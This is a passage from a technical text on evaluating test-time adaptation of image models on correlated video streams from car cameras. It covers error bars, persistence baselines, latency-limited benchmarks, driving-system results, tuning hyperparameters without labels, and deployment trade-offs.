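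The last two rows need a window long enough to average out chance. If correlation multiplies the variance of measured accuracy by 19, the 1,800 frames in a minute give about as precise an estimate as 95 independent ones. A model with a steady accuracy of 75% would then fall below 70% in about 13% of minutes by chance alone. The engineer should therefore check the frozen model's accuracy in the same minutes before attributing a drop to adaptation.

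Recovery time, as Zhou and colleagues define it, is harder to measure because it depends on the model's true error at a single moment, and one second of video is too little to estimate that. One solution is to save a copy of the adapting model every few seconds after the car enters a tunnel and test each copy on a separate set of labelled tunnel images. With 100 entrances from different drives and an allowed failure rate of 5%, the model has recovered at the first step after which at most five of the 100 copies saved at any given step exceed the chosen error.

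To measure recovery time, the engineer must also know when each change happened. *AIBL* (2026), which presents a memory-based classifier for data streams, gives no recovery times for the Electricity dataset because nobody has marked when its changes occur. On a drive, the engineer can find the tunnel entrances on a map. Dusk has no definite start, so the share of time below the floor is the better measure for it.

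### Error bars on correlated frames

If a model is right on 90% of 10,000 independent frames, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{10{,}000}} = 0.003,$$

or 0.3 percentage points. With a correlation factor of 19, the effective sample size is about 526 and the standard error is 1.3 points. The 95% interval widens from 89.4–90.6% to roughly 87.4–92.6%, so a one-point lead over another model may mean nothing. The factor has to come from the sequence of right and wrong answers, because errors can be more or less correlated than the images.

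Resampling whole drives avoids having to estimate the factor. With 20 labelled drives, the engineer:

1. runs both models on every drive and records how many frames each gets right;
2. draws 20 drives at random, allowing repeats;
3. computes the difference in accuracy between the models over the drawn drives;
4. repeats the draw a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

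Each draw must use the same drives for both models. A hard drive then lowers both accuracies and largely cancels in the difference.

With only one long recording, the engineer can resample blocks much longer than the correlation lasts. The 90-minute example drive, for instance, divides into 18 five-minute blocks. This works well for a frozen model, but an adapting model carries its state from one block to the next. If it collapses in the fourth block and fails in the remaining 14, those later failures all result from the one collapse, but resampling would count them as separate evidence.

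Collapse can also make 20 drives too few. Suppose adaptation gains 4 points on 19 drives of equal length and loses 40 on the last. The average gain is 1.8 points, with a standard error of 2.2. About 36% of the resampled sets would omit the bad drive and give a gain of exactly 4 points. Even if none of the 20 drives had a collapse, the true rate could be as high as 14% per drive (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Repeating the test on the same drives with new random seeds does not help, because it measures the effect of the method's own randomness, not how the method would perform on other roads.

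### Copying the last label

High accuracy on an ordered stream may come from the order of the frames. If runs of one class average 50 frames, the label changes about once every 50 frames. A program that receives the true label after each prediction can predict that label for the next frame. It will be right about 98% of the time without using the images.

Žliobaitė and colleagues call this program the persistent classifier and use its accuracy $p_{\text{per}}$ as the zero point of a score, kappa-temporal:

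$$\kappa_{\text{per}} = \frac{p-p_{\text{per}}}{1-p_{\text{per}}},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy of the classifier under test. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that does no better than copying scores 0. On the Electricity dataset, where copying is right on 85.3% of records, Žliobaitė measured 88.6% for an ensemble of decision trees called Leveraging Bagging and 74.2% for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. Their scores are 0.22 and −0.76.

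A second score is necessary when one class dominates. In a dataset of daily ozone readings, 97% of days are normal, and copying the last label is correct on 95%. A classifier that always answers "normal" therefore has a kappa-temporal of 0.4, though it has learned nothing about ozone. Its Cohen's kappa is zero, because that score compares a classifier's accuracy with the accuracy of the same predictions in random order. Žliobaitė and colleagues recommend the geometric mean of the two scores, with negative values counted as zero, which is also zero for the ozone classifier.

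Five classifiers scored high on Cohen's kappa on the Electricity, forest-cover and network-intrusion datasets when the records were in their original order, but none beat copying the previous label. Giving each classifier the previous label as an extra input greatly improved it on the first two datasets, but the results were still only close to copying or slightly above it.

The deployed car camera can't use this baseline because it receives no true labels, and a program that copied its own last prediction would repeat its first answer for the whole drive. A negative kappa-temporal therefore does not show that a model adapting without labels is useless. On the stream with runs of 50, a model with 97% accuracy would score −0.5, but the baseline reaches 98% only if someone labels every frame immediately.

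Even a short delay in receiving labels removes most of the program's advantage. Suppose four classes are equally common and the class changes with probability 2% at each frame. A one-second-old label matches the current frame 58% of the time, and a ten-second-old label matches it 25% of the time, no better than guessing. Žliobaitė and colleagues left delayed labels to future work.

For an unlabelled stream, the useful comparison is between the adapting model and a frozen model whose output passes through the same kind of temporal filter, such as OATTA's. If the filtered frozen model matches the adapting model, the weight updates have added nothing. For a labelled test stream, the persistent classifier's accuracy is still worth reporting because it measures how predictable the labels are from their order.

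### Where adaptation helped and harmed on CIFAR-10-C

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) reports accuracy separately for 75 conditions (15 corruptions at five severity levels). The model was a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with batch normalization, and it received 10,000 images per condition in batches of 200. Each method started from the source weights in every condition.

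Batch statistics alone raised average accuracy by 12.17 percentage points, Tent by 13.29 and EATA by 12.25. The gains were largest where the source model was weakest. On the most severe impulse noise, Tent raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%. But each method did worse than the source model in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild changes of brightness, fog or contrast, in which the source model was already right on at least 90% of images. At the mildest brightness level, Tent lost 1.14 points and batch statistics lost 0.79.

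An average over the 75 conditions gives severe and mild corruption equal weight, but few cameras would encounter them equally often. At the highest severity, Tent's average gain was 24.93 points. If a camera's stream mixed frames like these with frames at the mildest brightness level, where Tent reduces accuracy, Tent would lower overall accuracy when the mild frames made up more than about 96% of the stream.

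EATA, the "inactive" method of the title, differed from batch statistics by only 0.09 points on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this small difference to EATA's filters, which discard unreliable and redundant images. The redundancy filter's threshold probably explains nearly all of it. Their version discarded an image if the cosine similarity between its predicted probabilities and a running average of earlier predictions was above 0.05. With ten equally common classes, that average is close to 0.1 for every class, so the similarity is always at least $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. The filter would therefore reject almost every image after the first batch, which makes the result better evidence about this threshold than about EATA. With 1,000 classes, the minimum similarity is 0.03, so a confident prediction can pass.

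Guha Majumdar and Saha computed error bars by resampling the 75 conditions. The interval for Tent's gain, 10.3 to 16.3 points, overlapped widely with those of the other methods, so they concluded that the ranking of the three was uncertain. However, the intervals are wide mainly because some corruptions are much harder than others, which affects every method alike. A paired comparison would remove that variation, and Tent's average was above that of batch statistics at all five severities. It would also be safer to resample the 15 corruptions as whole groups, because the five severities of one corruption are not independent.

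The long-stream test ran 256 batches through six severe corruptions without a reset, and none of the methods collapsed. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, Tent's accuracy was 76.4%, up from 74.4% the first time. Batch statistics had exactly the same accuracy both times, which suggests that the images were the same, so some of Tent's improvement may come from having already trained on them. The test is also short, since twenty minutes of motorway video contains more than twice as many 64-image batches.

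None of these experiments varied temporal correlation. The images were separate photographs with the classes mixed, so the count of six or seven harmful conditions does not apply to streams where images of the same class arrive in bursts. In those streams, using batch statistics hurts performance instead of improving it.

### Keeping up with the camera

Most evaluations pause the stream until the model has finished adapting. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) kept the stream running during adaptation. They tested nine methods with a ResNet-50 on severe ImageNet-C corruptions, using batches of 64 images on a desktop GPU.

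In the strictest version, a new batch arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, which was just enough time for the frozen model to process one. A method that was still processing an earlier batch missed the new one, and each missed batch counted as entirely wrong. The final score is therefore the share of batches processed multiplied by the accuracy on them. In the table, AdaBN uses batch statistics without weight updates, and CMF is a gradient-based method.

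| Method | Time per batch | Batches processed | Accuracy on those | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 38.7 ms | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| AdaBN | 41.1 ms | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 97.7 ms | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 20.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |

Without time limits, CMF was the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 corruptions. Under various time limits, another method beat it in 211 of 240 tests. ETA won the most tests, with 103, mainly when the limits were moderate. Rankings also changed with the corruption, the network and the hardware, so an engineer has to repeat the timing on the processor that will run the model.

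A single camera is unlikely to overload such a processor in this way. At 30 frames a second, 64 frames take 2.1 seconds to arrive, and Tent processes them in a tenth of a second. Overload becomes a problem when many cameras share a processor. Sreeram and colleagues' figures imply that one processor could serve about 53 cameras with the frozen model, but only about 22 with Tent. Even with a single camera, the first frame of each batch waits two seconds for the last one, unless the system predicts frame by frame and uses batches only for updates.

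Another test allowed one second of extra computing time in total, enough for about 20 batches with Tent, and then froze the adapted model. Five of the six gradient-based methods fell to 0.1% accuracy, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to normalization statistics that had not had time to settle. SHOT-IM, which kept the source model's stored statistics, stayed at 32.2%. Anyone who plans to adapt a model for a while and then freeze it, or to measure recovery time using saved copies, should check the frozen copy separately.

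*Tempora* did not vary temporal correlation. It drew batches independently and restarted the methods for each corruption. LAME, which relies on runs of images from the same class, did worse than the frozen model in all 240 tests. The penalty for missed batches may also be too harsh for video, where the last prediction often still applies a moment later. A model that adapts only on the batches it has time for would also see fewer near-duplicate images, but the experiments don't show how much that would help.

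### Results from complete driving systems

The most direct evidence about driving comes from Fang and colleagues, who measured planned paths and collisions. Their method, P²-TTA, updates 30,208 normalization weights out of the 131.8 million weights in a driving model called UniAD. It lowers the entropy of the model's perception outputs and also compares the car's predicted position with the position it later reached, which serves as a delayed label available without human labeling. The method keeps an update only if the updated model would have predicted the latest position better.

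They report results as recovery rates, the share of the damage from corruption that adaptation undoes:

$$\frac{\text{error when corrupted}-\text{error after adapting}}{\text{error when corrupted}-\text{error on clean images}}.$$

Severe noise raised UniAD's average path error from 0.94 to 1.38 metres, and adaptation reduced it to 1.25, reversing 29.5% of the increase. UniAD's predicted collision rate rose from 0.29% to 0.95% with the noise and fell to 0.72% with adaptation. Across six driving models, adaptation reversed an average of 36.4% of the increase in path error and 30.0% of the increase in collision rate.

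The first average depends heavily on one model, CoIRL-AD. Noise raised its path error only from 0.63 to 0.65 metres, and adaptation removed nearly all of that increase, for a recovery rate of 94.8%. Without CoIRL-AD, the average is 24.7%. Reports should therefore give the errors alongside any recovery rate.

On clean images, adaptation reduced the driving models' path error by 1.9% and collisions by 3.4%, averaged across five models. It also helped with a natural shift. A model trained only in Boston had a path error of 0.61 metres there and 1.06 metres in One-North, a district of Singapore. Adaptation reduced the One-North error to 0.90 metres.

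Accuracy in one part of the system did not guarantee accuracy in another. When P²-TTA used only the position signal, with all its safeguards in place, UniAD's path error fell, but its collision rate was slightly higher than without adaptation. The position signal can also fail. When Fang and colleagues combined motion blur with very large errors in the car's measured position and heading, the gain in path accuracy disappeared.

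They also divided the scenes into windows of five frames, which showed a failure that an average over the whole scene would have hidden. For SparseDrive, another of the models, adaptation without the safeguards helped in most windows, but in frames 21 to 25 the recovery rate was −27.5%, compared with 25.8% with the safeguards.

Frames in the recorded scenes are naturally correlated, but the test does not vary this correlation, and the windows cover only the first 35 frames of each scene. Timing is also a constraint, because UniAD's updates took 47 milliseconds on average on a data-centre processor, while a camera recording 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds.

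In a simulator where the model's decisions affected what happened next, the driving score rose for all five models tested. For one model, TransFuser++, the number of routes with a collision fell from seven to four. But there were only ten routes, and even if none got worse, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four. Where Fang and colleagues had several configurations, they also reported the best-scoring one, so the reported gains are probably larger than a setting chosen in advance would achieve.

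### Choosing settings without labels

Every adapting method has settings, such as a learning rate or a confidence threshold, and a deployed system has no labels for choosing them. Gong and colleagues point out that earlier methods typically assumed independent test images, so those methods' default settings probably work best on shuffled streams.

The two-class example with cars and lorries shows how such a setting can fail. On shuffled traffic, the drift $b$ towards "car" stays at zero whether the learning rate is 0.01 or 0.001. The higher rate adapts to rain ten times as fast, so it would score better on a shuffled test. But after twenty minutes on the motorway, $b$ is 1.2 at the higher rate and the model labels lorries as cars, while at the lower rate $b$ is 0.11 and the model still labels them correctly.

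Substitutes for accuracy that don't need labels can also lead to the wrong choice of setting. Choosing the setting with the lowest entropy would favour a collapsed model, because its predictions are all highly confident. Choosing the setting that agrees most with the frozen model would favour a learning rate of zero. Preferring evenly balanced predictions would penalize a model that correctly predicts "car" for twenty minutes while the stream shows only cars.

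A labelled archive of past drives is therefore hard to avoid, even for a method that needs no labels in use. *AIBL* sensibly splits the Electricity dataset by time, using the first 5,000 records to start the method, the next 5,000 to choose settings, and the remaining 35,312 for the test. For a fleet of cars, the engineer can choose settings on some drives and test on others, always in recorded order. The same setting should apply in all conditions, because tuning one separately for fog, for example, assumes that the system will know when it is in fog.

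A report should also show results at neighbouring settings. Fang and colleagues varied the weight of the position signal from 0.1 to 10. UniAD's path error stayed between 1.25 and 1.32 metres, compared with 1.38 without adaptation, so an imperfect choice would still have helped. Sreeram and colleagues, by contrast, used each method's default settings and one random seed. Better settings could change some of their accuracy rankings, but wouldn't let Tent process more batches unless it also updated less often.

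### Deciding what to deploy

We can now use the invented results from the start of the section to guide a choice for the road camera. Suppose 95% of its drives are by day and 5% are by night.

Leaving the model frozen preserves the behaviour its makers tested. Maharana and colleagues note that continual adaptation can make the source model lose the ability to generalize for which engineers validated it. A frozen model's average accuracy also doesn't depend on frame order, and an engineer can reproduce any of its mistakes from a single image. In the table, the frozen large model beats every other option in recorded order, by day and by night. If it fits the car's processor, the engineer should install it without adaptation.

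If it does not fit, the correction that takes the least compute is to adapt only the normalization statistics. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiment, this accounted for 12.17 of the 13.29 points Tent gained, and in *Tempora* it added only 2.4 milliseconds per batch. On video, the statistics have to come from a slowly changing, balanced memory instead of the current batch. In the table, these statistics lower accuracy by 1 point during the day and raise it by 9 at night, so using them all the time raises overall accuracy only if night makes up more than 10% of driving. For this car, it would lower overall accuracy by half a point. Using them only when the headlights are on avoids the daytime loss and raises overall accuracy by 0.45 points.

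Adapting the weights with a memory bank makes most sense when the shift is severe, lasting and unforeseen, and there is no time to collect labels. It is also an option for networks without batch normalization, which may have no batch statistics to adjust. OriTTA outperformed the frozen network, which shows that such updates can help when shift and class bursts occur together. For the road camera, though, the table shows that this method scores 78% at night in recorded order, 3 points below adapting the statistics, and 20% in its worst minute. The engineer should reject this option unless a collapse check or a lower learning rate improves both figures on held-out drives.

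Retraining is easiest to justify for a condition that returns every day. Labelled training can go over the same images many times and mix in old ones to prevent forgetting, which Maharana and colleagues list among its main differences from test-time adaptation. It can also correct concept shift, such as a change in the bus-lane rules, and it produces a frozen model that engineers can test before release. However, retraining requires labels and delays the update.

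Night is such a condition, so for now the engineer uses the adapted statistics whenever the headlights are on, and has people label 2,000 night frames, 20 from each of 100 drives. The engineer then trains a new version of the source model on these frames and the original daylight images, and compares it with the adapted statistics on held-out night drives, with frames in recorded order. Resampling those drives gives an interval for the difference in accuracy. The new version replaces the adapted statistics if it is at least as accurate at night, the interval excludes a meaningful loss, and it is no less accurate by day.
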